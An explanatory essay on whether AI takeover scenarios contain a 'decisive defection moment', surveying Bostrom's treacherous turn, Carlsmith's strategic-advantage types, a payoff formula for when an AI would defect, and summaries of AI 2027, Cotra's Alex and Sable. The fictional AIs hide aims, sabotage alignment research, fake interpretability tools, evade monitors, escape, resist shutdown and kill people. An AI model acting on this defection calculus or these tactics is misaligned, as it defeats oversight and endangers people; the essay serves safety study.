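# Whether AI transition scenarios contain a decisive defection moment

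## What a decisive defection moment is and how to find one in a scenario

An AI transition scenario is a story, or a sketch of one, about how the world gets from present-day artificial intelligence (AI) to systems that do most of the thinking a society depends on. Some scenarios follow a few companies month by month, with named models and dates. Others describe only a tendency in a page or two, such as firms handing one decision after another to software. Most of the authors work in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping such systems under human control. To turn the general claim that AI might escape control into a story, a writer has to decide who acts, by what means, and what everyone else is doing in the meantime.

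Scenarios are also useful to planners. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He has since worked with co-authors on *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it as an analysis of a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything.

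AI transition scenarios differ on how people might lose control, and in particular on whether there is a first moment at which AI resistance would work. Defection here means that an AI system acts, openly or in secret, against the people responsible for controlling it. The decisive defection moment is the first time at which an attempt to defect would succeed and nobody could undo it. A scenario can contain such a moment even if no AI ever tries to defect.

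The date of a decisive defection moment matters because people come to trust a machine by watching it work, and they give it more to do if it works well for long enough. How much they can learn from its good behavior depends on whether they could have caught it misbehaving and switched it off. If they could have, a system with hostile aims that understood this would have behaved just as well as a loyal one.

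Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this gap central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, treats it as a testing problem. Engineers must align an AI (give it the aims they intend) before it, or some set of AIs, is strong enough to kill them, and the alignment must still hold afterward. In their example, Bob is a candidate for dictator of the country, and his co-workers could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the post. But the townspeople can still overpower him and remove him, so his good behavior there is poor evidence of how he would behave with an army.

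Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether researchers could get around this problem by reading the AI's internal states, or by fooling it in the laboratory into thinking its chance to defect had come. They argue that any such test rests on a theory of how the AI's mind works and how it will change as it grows, and that nobody can check that theory until an AI has the real opportunity.

### The treacherous turn

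The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the same gap through a story in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that also circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He called it the treacherous turn. In the story, driverless trucks and military drones spread over the years, and occasionally one crashes or fires on civilians. Investigators blame poor judgement in the software, the makers improve it, and accidents fall. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests an early general AI in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and its behaviour inspires more confidence with every gain in intelligence. By now anyone still worried has a weak case, because earlier alarms came to nothing, whole industries and careers depend on going ahead, and the test results could not be better. The researchers let the system out, and once it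 is strong enough it strikes "without warning or provocation".

In this story, more intelligence makes the AI more cooperative while it is weak, but more dangerous past some pivot. The early safety trend is real, so it is hard to argue with at the time.

In Bostrom's account, the turn can happen without an early plan. Suppose that an AI's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For years the only way to do that is to give helpful answers and earn money, and it gets steadily better at both. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Until then, it had no hostile intention to detect. If the AI already has the upper hand when the idea occurs to it, nobody can stop it; if not, it may hide the idea until it does. Bostrom also describes an AI that lets its makers shut it down because it expects them to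 build a successor with similar goals. Such a system might even deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it trust their next design too much.

AI 2027 follows this outline closely, with one company's AI hiding its aims until it can win. Other scenarios leave out the single AI, the sudden strike, or the absence of earlier misbehavior.

The assumption that draws the most doubt is that the AI keeps a spotless record until it defects. The essay *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares draw a hard line between current AI and superintelligence where the reality is "much more continuous". In the online discussion of that essay, a defender of its position argued that there would be many Bobs, each more capable than the last. They would start with short coding tasks, move up to an intern's work and then a manager's,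 and perhaps end by governing a real town and a real province. The final betrayal would come as a surprise only if every one of them hid its intentions perfectly while still bungling other parts of the job. The defender expects visible failures that grow in size, so if people lose anyway, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all". A critic replied that people can repair every failure they catch and still have tested their monitoring only on AIs that could not win.

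Smooth progress in AI capabilities does not rule out a sudden defection. An AI's chance of success may climb in small steps from 5% to 95%, and its behaviour may still flip at one of those steps, because that is where defecting becomes its better option. But smooth progress gives AIs that misjudge their chances, or have little to lose, many occasions to try too early. Whether they would try depends on what they want and believe, not just on how their capabilities grow.

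### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Yudkowsky warns that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this to mean that humanity will at some point be in a situation where failing to restrain AIs, or to give them acceptable motives, has a real chance of being irrecoverable. He adds that a critical try need not be worrying. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one if the water might contain poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. Engineers also sometimes succeed the first time at things that allow no second attempt. The moon landing worked because they had learned enough from similar work with lower stakes. The fear with AI is that no lower-stakes work will be similar enough to the real case.

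In 2024 he tied the first critical try to the first time AIs hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power over everyone else to take control if they tried. Several AIs can hold such an advantage together, and he distinguished four cases.

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. An example would be a company's newest model, far ahead of every rival, that could break into military and power networks on its own and fend off every response.

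A set of AIs has a coordination advantage if they would win by acting together and are able to do so. Say a company uses one AI to check another's work. Either would fail alone, but if the checker approves everything the worker does, nobody else notices. Without a way to arrange this, the two have no coordination advantage, even if they would win together.

AIs have a short-term correlation advantage if they would win by all seeking power within a short period, each for its own reasons and without any arrangement between them. During a war, for instance, the systems that run ports, banks and power stations in several countries might stop obeying in the same week. The war could be the common cause, since it weakens everyone's defences at once. Seeing one AI rebel could also prompt the others to act, if they expect its capture to spoil their own chances or want a share of the winnings. Paul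 Christiano's correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at about the same time and each failure worsens the others, is an example of this type.

With a long-term correlation advantage, the same thing can happen slowly. One AI escapes from its laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country. Half a year later another does the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first, and more follow. People never quite manage to remove them all. The escaped AIs might even compete with one another while humans lose ground to all of them.

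Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly prevent a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. Preventing a coordination advantage is harder because much of that strength would come from other AIs, since stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender. Short-term correlation looks even harder to prevent, because cutting off communication between the AIs does not remove it. Long-term correlation is easier to deal with than short-term correlation, because people have months to contain one escape before the next. All of this depends on what counts as one AI. Carlsmith later preferred the simplest rule, which counts each running copy of a model as a separate AI. Under that rule, a thousand copies of one model need a coordination advantage, though copies probably share aims more often than different models do.

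A critical try need not involve any of the four. Suppose people make the economy depend on badly aligned AIs this year and realize their mistake only in five years, when they can no longer remove the AIs. The irrecoverable step was a human decision, made when no AI or group of AIs could have seized power. The AIs may gain an advantage later as a result. Or people may lose control to a process that nobody directs, as each round of competition leaves less room for human judgement. Carlsmith's scheme fits scenarios in which AIs take power better than scenarios in which people give it up.

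### Four dates that stories run together

The objection separates two dates, but a complete scenario has at least four: the decisive defection moment, when defection could first succeed; the day some AI comes to believe it could succeed; the day an AI tries; and finally the point of no return, after which people can no longer reverse course.

The four can occur far apart, although they fall close together in Bostrom's simplest telling. An AI may have the means to win but not notice for a year. An overconfident AI may believe too soon that it can win, try, and lose, which gives people a warning shot, meaning a harmful but recoverable failure that alerts them to a larger danger. An AI with acceptable aims may hold a decisive advantage and never use it, so the decisive moment passes without an attempt.

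The timing of the point of no return varies most. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that planners should care about the day they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, which may come years before any AI is in political control. He described three ways this could happen. A laboratory might hold a superhuman AI safely in isolation without anyone knowing how to align it, while other groups are about to build and release their own and there is too little time to persuade them not to. Weak and narrow systems might earn so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow down. Or AI persuasion tools might make public debate so tribal that no government can take the danger seriously. In the last two cases the AIs are still weak, and a decisive defection moment, if one comes, is well in the future.

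He allowed that influence might be lost gradually over several years, perhaps starting already, with no single day marking the loss. The point of no return also differs between actors. A safety team inside one company may run out of options long before a government that can still cut off the electricity. When a scenario includes the phrase "too late", it helps to ask who can no longer act and which remedy is no longer possible.

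The decisive moment can be hard to place exactly, because an attempt's chance of success may rise gradually across a series of ever stronger systems. Carlsmith distinguishes easy power-seeking, which is highly likely to succeed if tried, from attempts with a lower but still real chance. "Would succeed" is best read as the easy case. AIs may well try earlier, when their chance of success is lower.

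### When an AI would try: an illustration

Carlsmith compares the AI's choice to that of an employee who is thinking about stealing from her company. She thinks she has a 50% chance of succeeding, which would get her about $10 million and a life on the run, and she could be arrested if she fails. She weighs these outcomes against keeping her current job and how much she likes it. The numbers below are invented and don't describe any actual system.

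Let S be the value to the AI of a defection that succeeds, F the value of one that fails, and C the value of complying. If the chance of success is p, defection is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. This is more than C when p(S − F) is more than C − F. As long as S is greater than F, the AI therefore defects when

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

With S = 100, F = 0 and C = 20, the threshold is 0.2, so the AI defects once its chance of success exceeds one in five. If complying is worth 60 instead of 20, the threshold rises to 0.6.

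| Case | S | F | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Complying is worth more | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Failure is much worse | 100 | −100 | 20 | 0.6 |
| The AI dislikes the means (50 off S) | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0.4 |
| The AI expects a far better chance later | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0.9 |
| The AI expects its makers to replace it soon | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0.05 |

We can now put numbers on the problem with Bob's trial run. If the AIs in the first two rows each have a 5% chance of success, both comply, and so does an AI that values compliance at 95. An observer who sees only good conduct cannot tell the three apart. At a 50% chance, the first AI defects and the other two comply, so good conduct at that point is real evidence, provided the AI knew its chance of success.

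The threshold also affects what people see first. An AI that tries when p is just above 0.2 fails about four times in five, and the survivors learn something from the failure. At 0.6 it fails about two times in five. A story in which the first attempt is also the last therefore needs either a patient AI or a jump in capability that takes p past the middle range at once. As p approaches 1, F drops out of the sum, and the AI defects whenever success is worth even slightly more to it than compliance. This is why, as Carlsmith points out, the classic argument for expecting a takeover is simplest when the AI is overwhelmingly strong. Below that level, whether to expect a takeover depends on the details of the AI's options and motives.

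The formula applies only to an AI that makes plans, considers defection among them, sticks to the plan it picks, and cares about results far enough in the future to make use of the power it would gain. It treats success as all or nothing and uses the AI's own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Carlsmith also considers inhibition, an AI's aversion to what it would have to do to gain power, such as lying or stealing. The simple formula has no term for inhibition, and the table's fourth row includes it only by reducing the value of the prize.

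The largest simplification is that the AI chooses only once. In practice it could comply today and defect next year. If it expects a 90% chance of success by then, and expects to survive until then with its aims intact, compliance today is worth up to 90, so it waits. If it expects its developers to replace it with a stronger model that has other aims, waiting is worth little. One participant in the discussion of the non-review said an AI might try at odds of only 10% because more capable systems are coming and this is its best chance. In the formula, an AI with those odds defects whenever C is below 10.

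### Sorting the stories

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven of the best-known scenarios and finds that three variables are enough to tell them apart. These are speed, meaning whether capabilities jump suddenly; whether one system takes over or many do; and alignment, meaning what goals the AIs pursue and whether these match a badly chosen training objective or arose in training for some other reason. The paper also lists further variables, and the one closest to the question of a decisive defection moment is when and how a takeover becomes irreversible.

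They define takeover broadly, as any outcome in which AIs with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future, which can happen without any AI defecting. Specialists at the time also took scenarios other than Bostrom's seriously. Clarke and two colleagues asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among its possible causes. On average, the researchers gave 16% to a takeover by a single superintelligence, 16% and 18% to the two halves of Christiano's "What failure looks like", and the rest to war, misuse and other causes.

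Speed, number and goals explain why a story goes wrong. To find out whether it contains a decisive defection moment, a reader has to put four other questions to it:

1. Who could defect? It may be one AI, several that can coordinate, or many that act separately, and in some stories nobody needs to.
2. When would defection first succeed? The answer may be earlier than the first attempt, and some stories have no such date.
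3. What do people see beforehand? Good behaviour counts for little if the AI had no chance of winning, while a failed attempt counts for a lot.
4. Could people still act on what they see? A warning that arrives after the point of no return changes nothing, however clear it is.

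## One AI hides its aims until it can win: AI 2027 and similar stories

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to 2030. Its AI systems take over the company's research, one of them secretly turns against the company, and in October 2027 a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits. In one ending the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone, and in the other people shut the dangerous system down in time. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox (2026) say in a podcast introduction that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance.

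AI 2027 came out in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The group wrote the disastrous ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. Then they returned to the branching point and wrote the most likely path they could find to an outcome where people stay in control. They don't recommend either path. The year in the title was the single year they thought most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for an AI that beats the best human coders was 2030. The order of events matters more than the dates for finding a decisive moment.

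### How OpenBrain comes to depend on Agent-4

OpenBrain plans to use AI to speed up AI research. AI 2027 tracks the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out the other half of AI progress, which comes from adding computing power.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
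|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

There are signs of trouble well before Agent-4. In January 2027 the safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably hack into outside servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped. The test doesn't show whether Agent-2 would want to. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which makes officials in Washington more worried about losing the race. In April the team trains Agent-3 to be honest, and it fabricates data less and less often, but nobody can tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

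This becomes harder to settle in March, when Agent-3 gets a form of memory and reasoning, called neuralese, that doesn't pass through English. Until then, researchers could learn a good deal about what a model was thinking by reading its notes to itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the whole story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A good part of the plot therefore depends on one engineering choice that companies might not make.

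Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the story uses "Agent-4" to mean all of them together. A single copy doesn't care about being shut down, since that happens all the time during the work. But the collective wants to keep going and gain influence, for much the same reasons that companies and bureaucracies do.

Agent-4's aims came from its training, which mostly rewarded success on difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but only where the graders could tell honest answers from answers that merely looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 likes making research progress and treats OpenBrain's rules as constraints, the way a profit-minded executive treats regulations. Its job is to design the next system, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4.

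OpenBrain partly catches Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. That would make sense if Agent-4 had been subtly sabotaging those tasks and the noise disrupted the sabotage. The company also uses probes, tools that read a model's internal activity for signs of particular topics. They show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. But the probes also raise false alarms, and odd results are common in AI work. The safety team can show that its methods would miss a scheming AI, but this doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

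By this time Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity. The safety team wants to freeze it and go back to Agent-3. The leadership hesitates because the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October somebody leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. In both endings the committee splits 6–4.

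### The race ending

Six members vote to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little, and the warning signs go away, but its aims don't change. Agent-4 becomes more careful. It designs Agent-5 around one goal, making the world safe for Agent-4, and hides this inside research that looks much like ordinary alignment work. Weaker AIs flag some of its lies. When asked about them, Agent-4 says the research is too complicated to explain.

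OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. The company still monitors it with older models, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are far too weak to catch it, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and it makes sure none turns up. In one footnote, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading AI minds, which is right in every test case but wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Meanwhile, China's leader, frightened by his own safety experts' warnings, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The President refuses because America is winning.

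By December Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately give it no power to hypnotise people. It lobbies, gives good advice and trades favours, and they say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but the public remembers earlier scares that came to nothing and ignores the warnings.

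In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and the economy booms. Agent-5 now controls nearly all of OpenBrain's computing power with little supervision. Only the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it recognises behaviour it would choose itself. The two AIs have different aims, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both governments hand over more of their weapons industry to AI. By the end of the year their robot factories are making a million robots a month.

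The arms race ends in 2029 with a treaty. The two countries agree to replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which they believe will want both nations to flourish. The two AIs design it and the chips it runs on, and its real aims are a compromise between theirs. International monitors watch the replacement. Consensus-1 fills one special economic zone after another with factories until, in mid-2030, it decides the remaining people are too much of an obstacle. It kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

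### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, six members vote to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies had used to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from earlier weeks and ask each one the same questions about its past work.

The copies all give the same excuse, that the research is too complicated. But the outside researchers are experts who keep asking about details, and the isolated copies give contradictory answers. The team works out that Agent-4 had largely solved the problem of reading an AI's mind and had hidden the solution, so the leadership shuts it down.

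The replacement is Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It was trained in mostly the same way, so it is still misaligned, but the team would notice any serious plotting. The researchers then train a series of models, reading their thoughts to see what went wrong and adjusting the training. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is transparent and has the aims they intended. To protect the US lead, the government has meanwhile moved most of the trailing American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%.

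Safer-2 leads to Safer-3, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April 2028. The alignment team is then nearly back where it started, because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the case for trusting Safer-4. The team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out only when it is too late. Safer-4 turns out to be loyal. It has a decisive strategic advantage, in the previous section's sense, but doesn't use it against its makers because it doesn't want to.

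An AI does defect in this ending, though. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal without the Chinese government's knowledge. It admits that it cares nothing for China and would give the country up in return for resources in space. Around 2030 it helps sabotage Beijing's attempts to suppress protests, and the government falls. China's leaders had accepted AI-written evidence that their system was loyal, and had dismissed American warnings because they suspected a trick.

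The ending is good for most people, but a small committee controls the superintelligence and its members decide how far to share that control. Rodriguez and Cox don't count it as a success, and describe the endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

### When could Agent-5 first have won?

The candidates for the decisive moment come before the mass killing in 2030. The killing is clearly too late, because by the end of 2029 everyone in the story already knows that the AIs could overpower them.

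| Date | What happens | Could the AI win? | What people have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes | Probably not | Suspicious test results and a leaked memo |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises the government | Possibly, at high risk | Circumstantial warnings from a few critics |
| First half of 2028 | Agent-5 goes into wide use | Very probably | A convincing safety case and a booming economy |
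| Late 2029 | Consensus-1 replaces both AIs | Yes, and people know it | Two years of apparent loyalty |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills nearly everyone | It won long ago | No new warning |

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is evidence that Agent-4 could not yet win when the committee voted, although the vote looks decisive because the endings split there. When six members vote to slow down, Agent-4 mostly avoids drawing attention, and the company switches it off within weeks. Even in the race ending, people could still have changed course after the vote, for example when China offers a pause in November.

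December 2027 is a better candidate for a decisive defection moment. AI 2027 says that Agent-5 "could plausibly launch an overt coup right now", but that people could still probably pull the plug if they tried. A coup attempt would therefore have been a gamble, whereas a decisive defection moment requires near-certain success. AI 2027 also says that this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

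Together, these remarks put the decisive moment at about the turn of 2028, two and a half years before the attack. A more exact date is hard to give because losing control of an AI is different from losing a war against it. In early 2028 governments still had armies and nuclear weapons, and the robot factories had barely started. An open revolt that January might have ended in ruin for both sides. But Agent-5 didn't need to revolt, because officials were already accepting nearly all of its recommendations.

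Defection starts well before that. Agent-4 sabotages research in September 2027 and builds a disloyal successor in October and November. People could have undone both at first, but around the new year both become irreversible without any dramatic act, because nobody is left who would notice and could intervene.

Agent-5 waits because it cares much more about certainty than speed. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that Agent-5 would lose almost nothing by starting to colonise space a few years later, while a failed coup could stop it permanently. In the model from the previous section, an AI that expects much better odds later has a very high threshold for acting now. Agent-4 is in a more awkward position, because an AI that expects its makers to replace it soon has reason to strike early. It solves this problem by designing its replacement, Agent-5, to be loyal to it. If it had been unable to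 do this, it would have had to consider escaping more seriously. AI 2027 lists this as one of the reasons its story might go differently, along with the possibility that a company in a race would punish a failed escape only lightly.

People have the best evidence in October 2027, when the AI can't yet win. The evidence gets worse from then on, because the quick fixes remove the symptoms and Agent-5 later controls what the committee sees. Even this may be optimistic. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would catch Agent-4 at all, since it is better than any human at the relevant research. Without the October warning there would be no vote, and the story would be much closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

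### Many copies of one model: Cotra's story

Ajeya Cotra tells a similar story with fewer characters in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). A company called Magma trains one model, Alex, to do scientific research. People and automated tests score its work, and training pushes it towards whatever scores well. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce one, and that Magma makes only the obvious efforts at safety. She explores what would follow from these assumptions without claiming they are right.

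Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training and what its evaluators like to see. Sometimes the highest score goes to an answer that isn't honest, for instance when the evaluators are wrong and would mark down the truth. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and if Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by keeping quiet. So training favours a model that aims to look good, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", over one that is simply honest.

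Magma could hire more careful evaluators or set traps to catch dishonesty. She expects these measures to remove nearly all everyday bad behaviour, and Alex would pass every safety test Magma could devise. But it would pass by learning what careful evaluators like and how to recognise a trap. Honesty could at best score as well as this strategy, and only if Magma removed every situation in which deception earns a higher score. Some researchers have replied that training may settle on honesty because it is a simpler strategy. She finds this unconvincing because training would have to be strong enough to produce a brilliant scientist, yet weak enough to settle for a strategy that reliably scores worse.

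None of this is very dangerous in the laboratory, where Alex might tell white lies or flatter its evaluators. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, which do research that makes the copies faster, smarter and more numerous. Before long, change is too fast for the people at Magma to follow, and they can check only crude results, such as whether profits are rising. The best way for Alex to get high scores is then to seize control of the scoring. Cotra argues that Alex would also seek control if it had most other goals, because control would let it pursue them safely. The copies gather power and attempt a takeover when they expect to succeed.

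The defector here is Alex, a whole workforce of identical models that already runs the research economy. In *AI 2027*, the AI forms a plan against the company while the company can still shut it down. Alex doesn't need such a plan. It can keep seeking high scores as before, and the best way to get them changes when people lose control. An inspector might not find a plot in the laboratory, because Alex might not have formed one.

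People may still get a warning if some copies of Alex defect too early. Cotra expects Magma to respond by punishing the attempt in training, which would probably teach Alex to be more patient and make later warnings less common. The failed attempt would then leave people worse off, unless they stopped and changed how they train the model.

She doesn't present this as her main forecast. She expected slower progress, more specialised models, and no clear line between training and deployment. She gave more than a 5% chance that AI able to transform the economy would arrive within ten years of writing, and thought an earlier arrival was more likely to happen in roughly this way. The unclear line between training and deployment matters for the decisive moment because, if models spend years working in the real world while still learning, people have more chances to see an early attempt fail.

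### Sable and the gap between before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable comes to want things its makers never intended and hides this from them. It gets copies of itself out of the company and acquires money and human helpers. Later it unleashes a plague that leaves people more dependent on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this route as one guess among many and are confident only about the ending, in which everyone dies.

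The story depends on the line they draw between "before", when Galvanic could still shut Sable down, and "after", when nobody can. All of Galvanic's tests take place before, so it faces the testing problem from the previous section. This also means that people in the story can do their jobs competently and still lose. Better judgement alone would not save Galvanic, whereas it would have helped at OpenBrain, where the safety team sees the danger and six committee members ignore it.

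Sable also escapes, whereas Agent-4 stays inside its company. *AI 2027* argues that escaping would usually be a mistake for the AI, since somebody would eventually notice and the AI would lose the trust it gets by appearing loyal. An AI that stays inside gains power because people hand it over, in a process that involves records, meetings and votes, while an escaped AI can gain power where nobody is looking. The Sable story therefore gives people fewer chances to decide otherwise, though a company might detect an escape.

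The two views conflict most directly in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain's researchers learn to align AI by making many misaligned models and reading their thoughts while they can still switch the models off. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, the researchers can infer little from that experience about Safer-4, the first system they could not switch off. OpenBrain's alignment team has the same worry.

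### Buterin's reply: the defenders would have advanced technology too

In *My response to AI 2027*, an essay on his website, Vitalik Buterin (2025) challenges the story's account of the final attack. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but sets that disagreement aside. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about where it is today. The same story has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world capable of this should be able to protect its people from an engineered disease.

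He starts with measures that people are already developing. Better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would make it hard for anyone to infect the world quietly. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he says, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings.

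Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. An attacker with a superhuman bug-finder has the advantage only until software makers have one too and can find the bugs before they release a program. Against persuasion, he proposes that people use AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, so that nobody faces a superhuman persuader alone.

He doesn't promise that people would win, and a full-scale biological war waged by an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But defenders may not need a clean victory, because a high chance of partial failure could deter the AI from attacking. Deterrence works especially well against an AI like Consensus-1, which waits unusually long so that it can be almost certain of success. If people can hold its chance of success at 90%, it may keep waiting. They would have to keep improving their defences, though, because Consensus-1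 gains power while it waits. An AI that expected its odds to fall would also have a reason to attack sooner.

Buterin also says his argument depends on three conditions. First, local authorities must run their own physical security, and the AI must not control all of them. Second, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. Third, it must not control public information so completely that nobody bothers with defence. In the race ending, the first and third conditions have already failed by 2030. The AI has captured the governments and the media, and Consensus-1 runs on both superpowers' chips. The second-strongest AI, which Buterin expects to install the filters, has merged with the strongest.

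The best answer within AI 2027 to doubts about its biological attack is that people had already lost control two years earlier, so the attack doesn't have to be certain to succeed for the story to end badly. This is only a partial answer, because the story then depends on what happens in 2028. Rival AIs must side with each other against people, and nearly every important official must rely on advice from the same system. Buterin points out that many decision-makers already consult several AIs. If the others were nearly as good as Agent-5 and were on their users' side, Agent-5's ordinary lobbying would be much easier to spot. But it is unclear whether anyone in the race ending could build a loyal AI, since OpenBrain and DeepCent both fail to.

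### How much depends on one company's lead

Buterin concludes that defence is hopeless only in worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everybody else. He therefore worries about the common plan of having a well-meaning company or country win the race, because nobody could then resist if the winner's AI turned out to be misaligned. Carlsmith similarly advises keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system.

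OpenBrain's lead is small in calendar time. Other companies start out three to nine months behind, and DeepCent is two months behind when the committee votes. The progress multiplier makes the lead large. Two months at the March 2027 multiplier of 4 equal eight months of ordinary research on algorithms, and at the September multiplier of 50 they equal more than eight years.

So anyone who doubts the multiplier should also doubt the lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues are very uncertain here and say the move from a competent AI engineer to an AI better than people at everything could go up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. They also expect each approach to AI to run into limits, which would let a rival catch up while the leader is stuck. In the story, Agent-4 avoids this by inventing a new approach in time. The other American companies had been only months behind, but they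 drop out of the story's "race" ending after failing to get OpenBrain regulated in July 2027.

Members of the team have since proposed a plan that would prevent any such lead. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the US and China strike a verifiable deal to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", with several companies in several countries scaling up together. The plan shares Buterin's aim of keeping any one project from getting so far ahead that nobody else could stop it, though it isn't a reply to him and relies mainly on delay rather than on defence, as he does.

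## Several rival AIs compete for control: a 2026 variant of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) mostly removes the long lead that worries Buterin. Steven Veld wrote the scenario in a training program for AI safety researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped him plot it. He started from *AI 2027* and changed two things. OpenBrain begins 2027 with two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. When the government orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, Agent-4 resists.

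Kokotajlo welcomed the second change. He admits it was a flaw in *AI 2027* that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to switch it off, and he thinks a real system would probably find some way to fight, perhaps by escaping. This makes the original story less informative about dates, because a shutdown that the AI never tries to stop is poor evidence that it couldn't have stopped it.

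Veld also made smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts more competently, and AI persuasion matters more. He kept the 2027 dates to avoid changing too much at once, but he thinks much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035.

### A hospital accident and a loyal AI

Close competition pushes the companies to sell their best systems early, because they need the revenue to keep growing. In mid-2027 they release agents that can do much of the world's software engineering and other remote work, and unemployment jumps. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the program faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it knew an overdose was possible and didn't tell the engineers. Neuro-2 acted this way because its training had rewarded speed and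 never included the conditions that led to the deaths, not because it was plotting against anybody.

In response to this warning shot, people protest in several states and NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress makes the companies hand their best models to the Department of Energy for security testing and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. NeuroMorph also gets much better at detecting deception from a model's internal activity.

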